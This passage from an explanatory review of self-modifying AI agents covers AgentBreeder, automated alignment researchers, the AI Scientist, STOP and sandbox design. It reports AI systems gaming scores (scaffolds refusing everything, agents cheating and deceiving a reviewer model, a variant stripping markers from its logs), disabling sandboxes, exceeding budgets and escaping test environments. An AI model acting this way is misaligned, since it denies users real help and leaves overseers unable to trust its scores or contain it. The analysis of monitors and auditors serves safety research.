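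They also write that capability stayed the same or improved. This is true of the MMLU and GPQA runs, but the best scaffold from the DROP run scored 62.0 on capability, below both the best original (78.0) and the safest original (71.4). The DROP run also produced a more capable scaffold, at 79.0, but its safety score was only 46.4. So the search found much safer scaffolds and slightly more capable ones, but on DROP these were different scaffolds.

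The last row of the table is another case of objective hacking. Rosser and Foerster found that some scaffolds raised their safety scores by answering any question outside their domain with an apology and a refusal. The scaffold that scored 95.2 on safety lost 43% of its helpfulness. The evaluator was intact and correctly scored the answers as harmless. Rosser and Foerster noticed the problem because they measured helpfulness separately, and they excluded such scaffolds when choosing the best ones. In this run, as in the DGM experiment, people would not want to use the variant with the highest safety score.

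Two further experiments help show how much the score matters. When the search considered only capability, safety scores rose only modestly, so most of the gain in the main experiment probably came from scoring safety. Rosser and Foerster also reversed the safety score, so that harmful answers earned points. After ten generations, the most harmful scaffold scored 81.6, compared with 76.8 for the most harmful original. The new scaffold's reading comprehension remained ordinary. They had not told the Meta Agent to look for unsafe designs. Their conclusion that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones seems too strong, because the original scaffolds already gave harmful answers most of the time and the 4.8-point increase is far smaller than the safety gains in two runs of the ordinary search. The experiment does show that whoever chooses the score can use the same method to make scaffolds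 safer or more harmful.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety measurements, cites the 79.4% figure as evidence that the design of a scaffold matters for safety. The AgentBreeder results support that claim, but Rosser and Foerster describe their setup as a proof of concept that would need more comprehensive benchmarks to support stronger claims.

### Later work on safety scaffolds

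In 2026, several groups applied a similar method to the safety parts of a scaffold, such as rules, warnings from past failures and limits on tool use. *SHE* (2026) starts from a generic prompt, a few rules and one safety lesson in memory, and revises them over 20 rounds on 15 tasks. The researchers set aside another benchmark, AgentHarm, to test whether the improvements carry over to tasks not used in the search. But GPT-5.5 both proposes the revisions and judges safety on the main benchmark, so any blind spot it has could affect both.

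*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which one frozen model judges safety and a different frozen model judges helpfulness. The researchers added the helpfulness judge because the benchmark they used does not measure whether an agent completes its task. A scaffold that refused everything, like the one in AgentBreeder, would therefore be rated unhelpful.

It is less certain how well such gains carry over to other tasks. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) reports results on two benchmarks not used in the search. On AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, the evolved versions scored zero for unsafe outcomes, and evolving the scaffold raised the task success rate by 5.6 points. The full system still completed only 28.3% of the tasks, though this matched the best of the methods compared. On the other benchmark, evolving the scaffold raised accuracy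 only slightly, from 45.26% to 46.72%.

### Agents that improve other models

The most extensive test of whether agents can raise safety scores comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train other models to behave better. The agents changed those models' weights but not their own code or weights. Anthropic's blog presents the work under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

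The study covers ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, and spend about 30 minutes training a small open model of roughly two to seven billion parameters. A separate evaluator then tested the model. The agents could see one another's results and build on them, but could not use a stronger model to generate the training data.

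Each fault had between three and five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the training had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

On each benchmark, the evaluator measured the gap between the model's score before training and a perfect score, and calculated the fraction of it that the method closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, and gave a total of zero if any benchmark had failed to improve. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it about 27%. An agent therefore couldn't do well by concentrating on the easiest benchmark. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

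For each fault, Chen and colleagues withheld one further benchmark from the agents. The top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten faults. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, run with an auditing tool called Petri, the trained models did better on almost every fault. But when an agent optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

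These improvements were partial. In two sycophancy runs that served as comparisons for other experiments, the full system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could keep revising their methods and the researchers could not. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it somewhat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. Starting from a human idea did not change how well the agents did.

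In an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that agents outperformed human researchers on a single problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

One part of the newer study comes closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that produced the 65% score, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on a test that wasn't used in the search.

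Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but some built training data that imitated a benchmark, and some tried to mislead the model that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods reported for the ten faults came from these attempts. The true rate could be higher, since the final judge of cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues also warn that an agent more intent on a high score could behave worse.

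The design avoids the weakness that node 114 exploited. The agents never saw the test questions, the operating system kept them away from the held-out data, and they submitted a trained model rather than the records the evaluator would use to judge it. This is good evidence that agents can improve several safety scores without ruining the model, but only indirect evidence about the DGM, where the system being improved also does the improving.

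### Interpretability

Zhang and colleagues also claim that self-improvement could make agents easier to understand, but the DGM paper contains no experiment in which agents evolve towards that goal. The scores in AgentBreeder and in Chen and colleagues' study measure behaviour rather than ease of understanding.

Chen and colleagues required their agents to explain each method in a short paper, which a second model compared with the code. Agents had to do this before a method could run, but it earned them no points. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the methods as increasingly complex over the course of a run for all ten faults. Much of this complexity seems to have been unnecessary, since the more complex methods had little or no advantage over others from the same stage of a run. If self-modifying agents show the same tendency, their code may become harder to follow unless the score rewards clarity.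 Chen and colleagues suggest a related future experiment in which agents would improve on benchmarks of how faithfully their reasoning reveals what they are doing.

### The objection that safety is harder to score

A programming task comes with tests that the code either passes or fails. Safety depends largely on what an agent doesn't do, in situations that nobody can list in advance, and judging it often requires another model that has its own faults. If safety is therefore harder to measure than coding, a loop that improves whatever it can measure will improve coding faster and more reliably than safety, and may produce agents that only look safe.

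The DGM experiment gives this objection some support. Whether a tool ran is about as factual a question as any in AI safety, yet an agent gamed the score within two modifications. A better detector would probably fix the problem of faked tool calls, but it would help less with deception or the pursuit of power, where there is no log of what really happened.

Chen and colleagues accept much of the objection. They chose faults that already had public benchmarks, and they cite an argument by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving (2026) that automated research can be dangerous where people cannot easily judge the results, because errors go unnoticed. New or rare faults have no benchmark. Other faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, whereas the agents in this study could test an idea in half an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore think safety may improve more slowly than capability.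 Anthropic adds that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

They propose to make more aspects of safety measurable by training models to predict which faults the next generation of AI will have, estimating the probability of very rare failures, and turning a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a full test.

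The DGM paper does not directly answer the objection. Zhang and colleagues call self-improvement a "promising, albeit challenging" route to safety, and they treat higher benchmark scores as necessary but not sufficient. They consider bringing human judgment into the score, through people's ratings or models trained to predict them, but say that each approach raises problems of scale, reliability and changing human values. They claim only that self-improvement could make agents safer if the evaluation included safety, and they leave open how to build an evaluation good enough for that.

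## The critics' case that precautions and framing fall short

The builders of self-modifying agents leave the hardest safety problems to future work. Critics think the builders should have solved more of these problems before going ahead, or should not be going ahead at all. Some say that sandboxes and monitoring work for today's weak systems but won't hold stronger ones. Others object to the work itself, because it advances a dangerous capability however careful the researchers are. Critics also complain that optimistic papers and workshops make recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, which build better ones still) look like ordinary research.

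These complaints call for different remedies. A stronger sandbox would address the worry that an agent will escape, but not the objection that nobody should build it.

People were already arguing about this in August 2024, nine months before the DGM, over another system from Sakana AI.

### The AI Scientist

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that comes up with ideas for machine-learning research, writes and runs the code for experiments, and turns the results into papers for about $15 each. The system edits the code of its experiments but not its own scaffold, so it is not quite a self-modifying agent. Lu and colleagues suggested that a later version could do research on its own code.

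"The AI Scientist: Towards Fully Automated Open-Ended Scientific Discovery" states that its system had "minimal direct sandboxing" and describes what happened as a result. In one run, the experiment code relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until someone intervened. In another, the system saved a copy of the model at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran past the time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. It also occasionally imported unfamiliar software libraries.

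Lu and colleagues advised users to run the system under strict sandboxing, with containers, storage limits, and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. They also saw benefits in the lack of guardrails. For example, they had forgotten to create a results folder for one set of experiments, and the system corrected the omission in every successful run.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, thought the sandboxing advice was good but that the team should have followed it. He considered sandboxing the bare minimum for an AI that writes and runs its own code. He called the episode a harmless toy example and welcomed it because it gave people an early look at a future problem. The reception bothered him more, since the team had shared the incidents as "bloopers". He also saw signs of instrumental convergence, the idea that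 systems with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as more computing power or more copies of themselves.

A commenter on the post, nostalgebraist, checked the released code and reached a more mundane conclusion. The time limit in the team's screenshot seemed to be part of the experiment script, which the system was supposed to edit. In the released version, the separate program that runs the experiments was out of the system's reach, and none of the prompts told the system to leave the time limit alone. The relaunching probably came from a confusing instruction about the command for running the script, and the saved copies were just wasteful. The screenshots matched nothing in the published logs, so nostalgebraist could not rule out that an earlier version had contained a warning.

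The popular story that the AI Scientist rewrote its own run script to get more time is therefore probably wrong, which makes the episode poor evidence that the system was seeking power. But this is a weak defense of the team's precautions, because nostalgebraist's explanation is that there was no sandbox to escape from and no known rule to break. Another commenter compared the system to a junior engineer who misunderstands a task, and pointed out that a system still bypasses a limit when it does so by mistake.

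Some of the same researchers have since collected 26 anecdotes of AI systems surprising their developers, in a paper titled *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Jeff Clune is an author of that paper and of the AI Scientist and DGM papers. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI, and that if AI can find creative ways around guardrails, "we cannot guarantee its safe deployment."

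The DGM's builders did use sandboxes, so Mowshowitz's main complaint doesn't apply to them, but a remark he quotes from the researcher Anders Sandberg does. Sandberg accepts that people exploring what a system can do will trade away some safety, and thinks this is fine while the risk is low, but he worries that they get used to it. He compares AI to ordinary computing, where the industry put capability ahead of security and has found security very hard to add afterwards. He thinks AI could go the same way, with unsafe practice as the default until a serious disaster.

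### Why such episodes stop causing alarm

About a month after the AI Scientist appeared, Scott Alexander (2024), in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, asked why incidents like the one involving its time limit have so little effect on people. He accepted the explanation of Jimmy Koppel, the only person he could find who had looked into the time limit in depth. The coding tool inside the AI Scientist shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. If the error is that time ran out, removing the limit is an obvious fix.

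Alexander's other example is OpenAI's o1, also known as Strawberry. Testers asked it to hack into a protected file, but the file was inaccessible because they had set up the sandbox badly. The model got into a misconfigured part of the system and created a new sandbox that contained the file. OpenAI called this benign but noted that it had elements of power seeking. Alexander didn't find it very impressive either, since the testers had told the model to hack and had left the system insecure.

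Alexander is troubled by the accumulation of such cases. In 2010, he writes, people could easily have said what a dangerous AI would do: lie to its users, do things its creators didn't want, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. AI systems have now done all of these in some form, and each time the cause has turned out to be boring. He imagines a future in which everyone knows that AI systems try to escape and copy themselves across the internet, and everyone leaves the problem to the cybersecurity staff. He argues that if every case has an innocent explanation, it becomes very hard to draw a line at which people should stop, though he doesn't say that those who dismiss any particular case are wrong about it.

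The DGM variant that removed the markers from its logs fits this pattern, because the removal may also have been an accident. A reader who understands how it happened has little reason to be frightened, but may find the next case just as easy to explain unless researchers decide in advance which results would make them stop.

Events in 2026 count partly against Alexander's prediction. Schlak (2026) reported in *Der Spiegel* (*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*) that an OpenAI agent had escaped from a protected test environment, broken into another AI company's systems and stolen data, and that nobody discovered this for several days. The incident alarmed people, including some enthusiasts for the technology, so an attack on an outside company can still get attention. It is less clear that a harmless precursor in a laboratory would, though that is the stage at which acting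 would be easiest.

### Few people have assessed the DGM itself

Established safety researchers have published very little about the DGM or Hyperagents in particular. Most of the direct responses are blog and forum posts by little-known writers, and they don't amount to an expert consensus.

flyingpenguin's *Darwin AI Ward*, a polemical blog post, is a fair example. It attacks the DGM as a system that judges its own success, with no external accountability. This overlooks the benchmarks, which other people wrote and which the agents could not choose. The post is on firmer ground about faked test results, but Zhang and colleagues had reported that problem themselves.

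The more useful outside work is experimental. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) uses the DGM as a case study in security, and *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines what happens to safe behaviour as agents improve.

Prominent critics mostly discuss recursive self-improvement in general, often with AI systems that design their own successors in mind. The DGM, by contrast, spent two weeks rewriting the scaffold around a frozen model. The general criticism may still apply to the DGM, but anyone who makes that argument has to show how it applies.

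### Precautions that may not scale

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, makes the most careful case that existing precautions won't be enough. One of his targets is the company Recursive. According to Schlak, Recursive is Clune's own startup, where he has been pursuing self-improving AI since the beginning of 2026, and it has raised more than $650 million. On its website, the company describes its work as "pioneering safe, self-improving superintelligence". Conitzer objects to the word "safe" because he thinks that researchers don't understand the risks, and that nobody can justify such a claim until they do.

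Conitzer bases this partly on an event that FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, held in October 2026. His working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One suggestion was to fix cybersecurity weaknesses first. Another was to make sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes, which he doesn't think was a joke. He concluded that the members had very different outcomes in mind.

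The process might fizzle out. Conitzer thinks people imagine roughly three levels of outcome if it doesn't. The AI might be a much stronger version of today's, better at hacking and proving theorems but still mostly confined to computers. It might run factories and robots while reasoning in terms that people can follow. Or it might think in ways people cannot understand, so that asking for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Better computer security would be sensible preparation for the more modest outcomes but would do little about the stranger ones. Conitzer doesn't know how to argue that the process will stop at a particular level.

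He also doubts that human oversight would remain meaningful. If the AI does all the work and people only approve each step, then as the steps get harder to understand, people may approve them because the AI argues that they are safe. He gives the example of a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges are inclined to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to resist a superhuman AI's arguments about a more capable successor.

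He thinks handing the safety work to AI doesn't solve this. If people fully automate alignment research, the last alignment work they do is creating the AI that takes over the research, and they have to get it right without a clear idea of what they are preparing for. He would still prefer some such process to none.

Conitzer has no experiments behind these arguments, and failing to understand a risk does not show that it is large. But he and the builders disagree less about the facts than one might expect. In Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues accept that safeguards such as sandboxing may become strained as systems get stronger. They think it reasonable to continue under the present safeguards while safety research catches up. Conitzer would like more clarity about the possible outcomes before anyone starts the process.

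### Whether anyone should build it

Some scientists have proposed that AI developers not cross this line without human consent. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists from China and the West. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). FAR.AI's web page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the signatories. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The signatories then presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

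One of IDAIS's red lines rules out AI systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves without explicit human approval and participation. It covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater capability.

Whether the DGM crosses this line depends on what counts as approval. People designed, started and paid for the experiment, and they wrote the prompt that guided each diagnosis. That could count as both approval and assistance, unless people must approve each improvement, since child agents entered the archive without anyone's permission. The signatories don't settle which kind of approval is required. They wrote more than a year before the DGM appeared and were concerned with catastrophic risks, so their statement is hard to read as a judgment on a small programming agent.

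The signatories also put the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This part of the statement is harder to meet. Zhang and colleagues reported finding no evidence of harmful behaviour in the DGM, but they did not show that it won't occur, and nobody has shown this for a self-modifying agent built on a language model.

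A common reply to calls for restraint is that someone else will build the technology anyway. Conitzer examines this with a simple game in which two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts it gains a benefit of 1 but causes an expected damage of *r* to both players. He considers two extremes. In one, the risks add up, so two projects cause an expected damage of 2*r*. In the other, two projects are no more dangerous than one, as would be true if the technology either always ended in disaster or never did.

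If the risks add up, starting a project changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. If they don't add up, it changes the result by 1 − *r* when the other player holds back, but by a full 1 when the other has already started, because the damage is coming in any case. This gives the following outcomes:

| Expected damage *r* | Risks add up | Risks don't add up |
|---|---|---|
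| Below 1/2 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both start, and both lose (a Prisoner's Dilemma) | Both start, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Either neither starts, or both start and both lose |

The argument that "they will do it anyway" is strongest in the last cell. If the other player is certain to go ahead, joining in is the better choice. But holding back together is also stable, and both players prefer it. Conitzer thinks the real situation is somewhere between the two extremes.

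He then asks how sensible people could end up in the worse outcome. He imagines two neighbours who share a house that may be very flammable. For years they have both lit tiny candles without harm. One day the shops sell only very large candles. Each neighbour expects the other to keep lighting candles, so both light a large one, though either would refuse if living there alone.

For a run of the DGM, *r* is presumably tiny, so the game gives no reason to stop it. The candle story suggests a less direct objection, that small experiments keep up a habit that will be hard to break when the stakes rise. Sandberg had much the same worry in 2024. It is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether small experiments make researchers more willing to do dangerous ones. Researchers might equally learn from the small experiments where the danger lies.

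### Treating it as ordinary research

In early 2026, the magazine Foom reported on plans for a workshop on recursive self-improvement at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference. It described the event as a first formal workshop on the subject. The organisers expected more than 500 people, and they wrote little about safety in their proposal or on their website.

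David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and the institute Mila, told the magazine it was "unconscionable". He said people were treating the subject like an arcane mathematical problem, and that this showed how unserious the field is about its effect on society. Mingchen Zhuge, the workshop's main contact, replied that the organisers could make the emphasis on safety clearer and would welcome research on it. But he thought the field was at an early stage and wanted to encourage a broad range of methods.

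Krueger's criticism doesn't fully apply to the DGM and Hyperagents papers, which both discuss safety at some length. A critic could still say that a safety section makes the project look like normal science with normal precautions, when the question should be whether to do it at all. This differs from a charge of safety-washing, because researchers can be sincere about their precautions and still make the project look more routine than it is.

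Zhuge's defence also depends on how early the stage is. Clune told *Der Spiegel* that he puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He thinks solutions to all the remaining obstacles exist and only need refinement. Someone who believes this has less reason than Zhuge to leave safety research for later.

The critics' case needs updating too. Foom notes that most of the classic assessments of recursive self-improvement predate modern AI development and largely haven't been updated. The methods now called recursive self-improvement also differ a great deal technically, so one judgment is unlikely to fit them all.

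### Co-improvement as a safer aim

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, argue that researchers should stop trying to remove people from the process of improving AI and instead build AI that is good at doing research with them. They call this goal co-improvement.

The critics think collaboration between people and AI would be faster because the two are currently good at different things, and because major advances in AI have taken human researchers much effort, including many dead ends. They think it would be safer because people could steer the work at every step, while a fully autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as "solving AI" in a way that ignores human needs. People would also understand more of the work, since the collaboration should increase their knowledge along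 with the AI's abilities.

Weston and Foerster want developers to measure and train AI's ability to collaborate with people, as they already do with coding. New benchmarks would test how well an AI helps people choose problems, design experiments, analyse errors and write up results. People and AI would also develop safety methods together, including the values the AI should follow.

The DGM involves little co-improvement. People set up the loop and watched it, but they didn't help choose individual changes. In a co-improving version, a researcher might discuss each diagnosis with the agent before it edited itself. Each step would be slower, though perhaps less wasteful, since almost half of the agents in the SWE-bench run lost the basic ability to edit code.

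Weston and Foerster expect that successful co-improvement would still produce a superintelligent system able to improve itself, but they disagree with the builders of autonomous systems about how to get there. They present no experiment showing that co-improvement is faster or safer. If it turned out to be slower, competition would push developers back towards autonomy. Conitzer's worry about oversight also applies, because a human partner who no longer understands the research adds little protection.

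This criticism comes from within the field. Jakob Foerster, one of the critics, also co-wrote the AI Scientist, AgentBreeder and Hyperagents papers, and Hyperagents came out three months after the proposal. He may see no conflict in studying self-modifying agents while preferring a different long-term aim.

### The case that the risk is overstated

Other researchers think current systems are a long way from anything dangerous. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak in June 2026 that algorithmic self-improvement still depends on humans, for two reasons. People decide which part of the code the AI should improve, because today's models cannot break an instruction as broad as "develop a superintelligence" into tasks. AI is also not good enough at verifying its own results, which Yang calls "the real gap". Without a way to distinguish good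 changes from bad ones, self-improvement may stall after the first round.

The DGM fits this description, since it could tell good changes from bad ones only because people had written the tests. Charles Foster of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made a related point in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. He said there is "a big gap" between a benchmark made up of self-contained tasks with easily checked answers and what AI research would require, though he still regarded the benchmark as an early warning sign.

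Sceptics also argue that because the model is frozen, the gains from changing only the scaffold should eventually run out. In Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues caution that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Weston and Foerster likewise describe full recursive self-improvement as a theoretical vision.

Turchin (2018) supports part of this view in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*. Turchin distinguishes improvements to an AI's hardware, learning, code and goals, and expects diminishing returns at each level. By that reasoning, repeatedly rewriting a scaffold should bring smaller and smaller gains. But Turchin also argues that many small gains at different levels could combine into a mild form of superintelligence, even without a recursive loop. A limit on what scaffolds can do would then limit the DGM, but not a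 developer who improves scaffolds, training methods and hardware at the same time.

AI companies already automate some of their own research. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026), an Axios article, cited an OpenAI employee who said the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people direct. Anthropic says that AI leads about 26% of its research and development. Critics of the alarm argued that these reports reflect the automation of coding, not an approaching catastrophe. Scribner also concluded that recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

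Conitzer tried a small version of this. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The resulting model was poor, as expected with so little computing power, but the system needed only one general prompt to complete the job. When he asked for improvements, it tested many ideas, and some seemed to work. He takes this as evidence that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, but not that it can invent the ideas needed to produce a successor better than itself.

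## Whether a sandbox covers the risks that matter

Researchers who build self-modifying agents usually name a sandbox first among their precautions. How much a sandbox helps depends on the risk, and these agents pose at least five. The table lists them with the main precautions that the DGM and similar projects report.

| Hazard | Main precautions | How they act |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the host machine | Isolated containers; little or no network access | Block the damaging action, whatever caused it |
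| Runaway resource use | Limits on time, memory and spending | Stop a process when it reaches the limit |
| Tampering with the evaluator | Tests and scoring code outside the agent's reach | Block edits to the scorer, but not misleading input to it |
| A harmful trait that passes to descendants | An archive with full lineage; people who monitor changes | Help people trace and undo a change once somebody notices it |
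| Harm after someone takes a variant out and uses it | No deployment; advice against use without a sandbox | Depend on what people choose to do |

A sandbox directly addresses damage to the host and runaway resource use. It protects the evaluator only if the evaluator runs outside it, and it does very little about inherited traits or harm in later use. It therefore does little about one of Zhang and colleagues' own main worries about the DGM, which is that misalignment could grow over successive generations.

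### Damage to the host and runaway costs

A container gives a program its own file system and a restricted view of the machine. If an agent runs a command that deletes every file it can find, it deletes only the container's files, and the researchers can start a new container. The DGM's agents had limited network access and could not modify the host, so the researchers' computers were probably safe.

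The protection depends on how well the sandbox contains the agent. In 2026, test environments at leading AI laboratories failed to contain their agents. These incidents bear on the DGM only indirectly, because the agents weren't rewriting themselves and ran on far stronger models than the DGM's. But they show that even an expert organisation can overestimate its own sandbox, so a phrase like "limited network access" needs more detail.

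Limits on time and memory are just as direct. They would have stopped the AI Scientist run in which processes multiplied until someone intervened. However, much of the cost of running an agent comes from model providers outside the container, which charge for every call, and limiting the container's processors doesn't cap that bill. Ganesan found this out when one of the Infinity Machine's agents worked for 40 minutes and used $7.15 of model calls, which pushed a $10 session to $13.88. The system now has a spending cap for each run, $4 by default, and checks it before every call.

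### Limits that the agent can edit

A container or a spending cap works because the agent can't change it. The 2023 STOP experiments show that such limits can fail when the agent is able to change them.

STOP's improver programs had budgets for how often they could call the language model and the scoring function. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce these budgets, most programs kept to them at first. But programs that ignored them performed better, so the search selected those. New versions also often left out the written limits, supposedly for simplicity, and at least one program tried to create a new model object with a larger allowance.

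Zelikman and colleagues then measured how often a model would bypass a sandbox that the improver controlled through a setting in its own code. They had GPT-4 write 10,000 independent improvements of the starting program, and used a simple text search to flag any that switched the sandbox off or contained a command that could run code without it. They ran the same test with GPT-3.5, and repeated both tests with a warning in the starting program not to change the setting.

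| Model | Warning included? | Programs flagged, out of 10,000 | 95% confidence interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 42 (0.42%) | 0.31% to 0.57% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 46 (0.46%) | 0.35% to 0.61% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 12 (0.12%) | 0.07% to 0.21% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 17 (0.17%) | 0.11% to 0.27% |

The warning didn't help either model, and the slight increases were not statistically significant. Where the programs' comments discussed removing the sandbox, they gave efficiency or a similar reason.

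These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Both models are long out of date, and the text search could miss subtler methods or flag harmless code. It also measured only what the models wrote in one step from the same starting program, not what happened over many generations. But if each edit independently had a 0.42% chance of removing the sandbox, a run of 80 edits would have a 1 − 0.9958⁸⁰ ≈ 29% chance of removing it at least once. This is not an estimate for the DGM, whose sandbox was not a setting in the agent's code, but it is a reason not to count a sandbox that is such a setting as containment.

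A small experiment with newer models supports the same conclusion. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, compared several ways of improving an agent's scaffold, which they call a harness. One method only added written rules to the agent's instructions, the first of which forbade it to finish with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks from the Django project, the number of runs that ended without proper checks rose from three (15%) to six (30%). Another method added code that blocked the agent from finishing without those checks, and the number fell to zero. The sample is tiny, the second method also changed other parts of the scaffold, and the rule concerned quality more than safety. But an agent that can ignore an instruction to test its work can presumably also ignore one to stay within its permissions.

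### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

An agent that cannot edit its evaluator can still influence the score through what it submits. The DGM's node 114 did this by removing the markers that the detector needed.

In an odder example from STOP, the scoring code for one task counted how many predictions matched the correct labels and divided by the number of test cases. When a modified program returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, the code reported an accuracy of over 1000%. This probably happened because NumPy, the Python library that did the counting, can compare every prediction with every label when certain array shapes don't match. With *n* test cases, this makes *n*² comparisons instead of *n*, so dividing by *n* can give an "accuracy" as high as *n* × 100%. No sandbox would have prevented this, because the error was in the scoring code's own calculation.

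A sandbox can also contain the answers to the tasks used to test the agent. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* reports that this happened in Hyperagents and the DGM with Polyglot-style tasks, where the agent's container held a code repository whose history still included the hidden tests and a reference solution. In preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes retrieved them. The Hyperagents researchers confirmed the leak and the proposed fix, which was to remove the history. The older models in the original experiments may never have exploited the leak, so this doesn't show that the published scores are wrong. The leak existed even though the containers isolated the agents from the host as intended.

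Estimates of how often self-modifying systems interfere with their own results are still rough. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for changes that compromise how a system runs, scores or selects variants, records results, or passes material to later iterations. An obvious case would be a change that replaces the measured accuracy with a fixed value of 1.0 before saving it.

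The researchers first needed an auditor whose accuracy they could check. They had GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits into recorded changes from real runs. In each pair, one edit was tampering and the other was similar but legitimate. A cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged 89.6% of the edits correctly when given their locations. When it had to search the whole change, it found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the legitimate edits.

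Wang and colleagues then used Luna to audit published runs. It flagged at least one problem in 63.1% of the DGM's iterations and 73.6% of those in Hyperagents. The definition of a problem covers faults such as incomplete records as well as false scores, and it doesn't require intent or a benefit to the variant, so these rates don't measure deliberate cheating. A flagged problem also doesn't mean that an agent reached the official benchmark scorer.

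False alarms could inflate the rates considerably, because a change usually contains several edits. If an auditor had a 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless edit, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 48% of clean changes containing ten edits. The true figure should be lower, since the planted legitimate edits were designed to resemble tampering and most ordinary edits don't. I think the audit is good evidence that such problems occur in real runs, but weak evidence of exactly how often.

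Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the scoring scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, where the agent can't edit them directly. This doesn't make the scripts correct or stop an agent from submitting misleading results, so the scripts still need their own tests.

### A design that does not rely on cooperation

Ganesan's Infinity Machine is the most explicit attempt among these systems to enforce such boundaries in code. It searches for solutions to research problems, such as finding smaller quantum circuits, and can propose changes to its own prompts and tools. Ganesan argues that containing such a system should not depend on the model's cooperation.

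Each agent that works on a problem gets a fresh sandbox, with the network off by default and a read-only root file system. The sandbox never contains the scoring programs, the hidden test data or any credentials. When the agent finishes, the kernel (the protected part of the system) scores its solution in a separate sandbox. The kernel also records the agent's tool calls itself instead of relying on the agent's account. The DGM's detector for faked tool use had no such independent record.

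The kernel rejects a proposed change to the agent without testing it if the change alters a protected file by even a single byte or touches more than 12 files. Otherwise, it compares the old and new versions on two sets of tasks, one of them held out. The new version may not score more than 0.03 lower on either set or cost more than 1.5 times as much to run. If its score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the change for a person to review, presumably because a jump of that size may come from a loophole.

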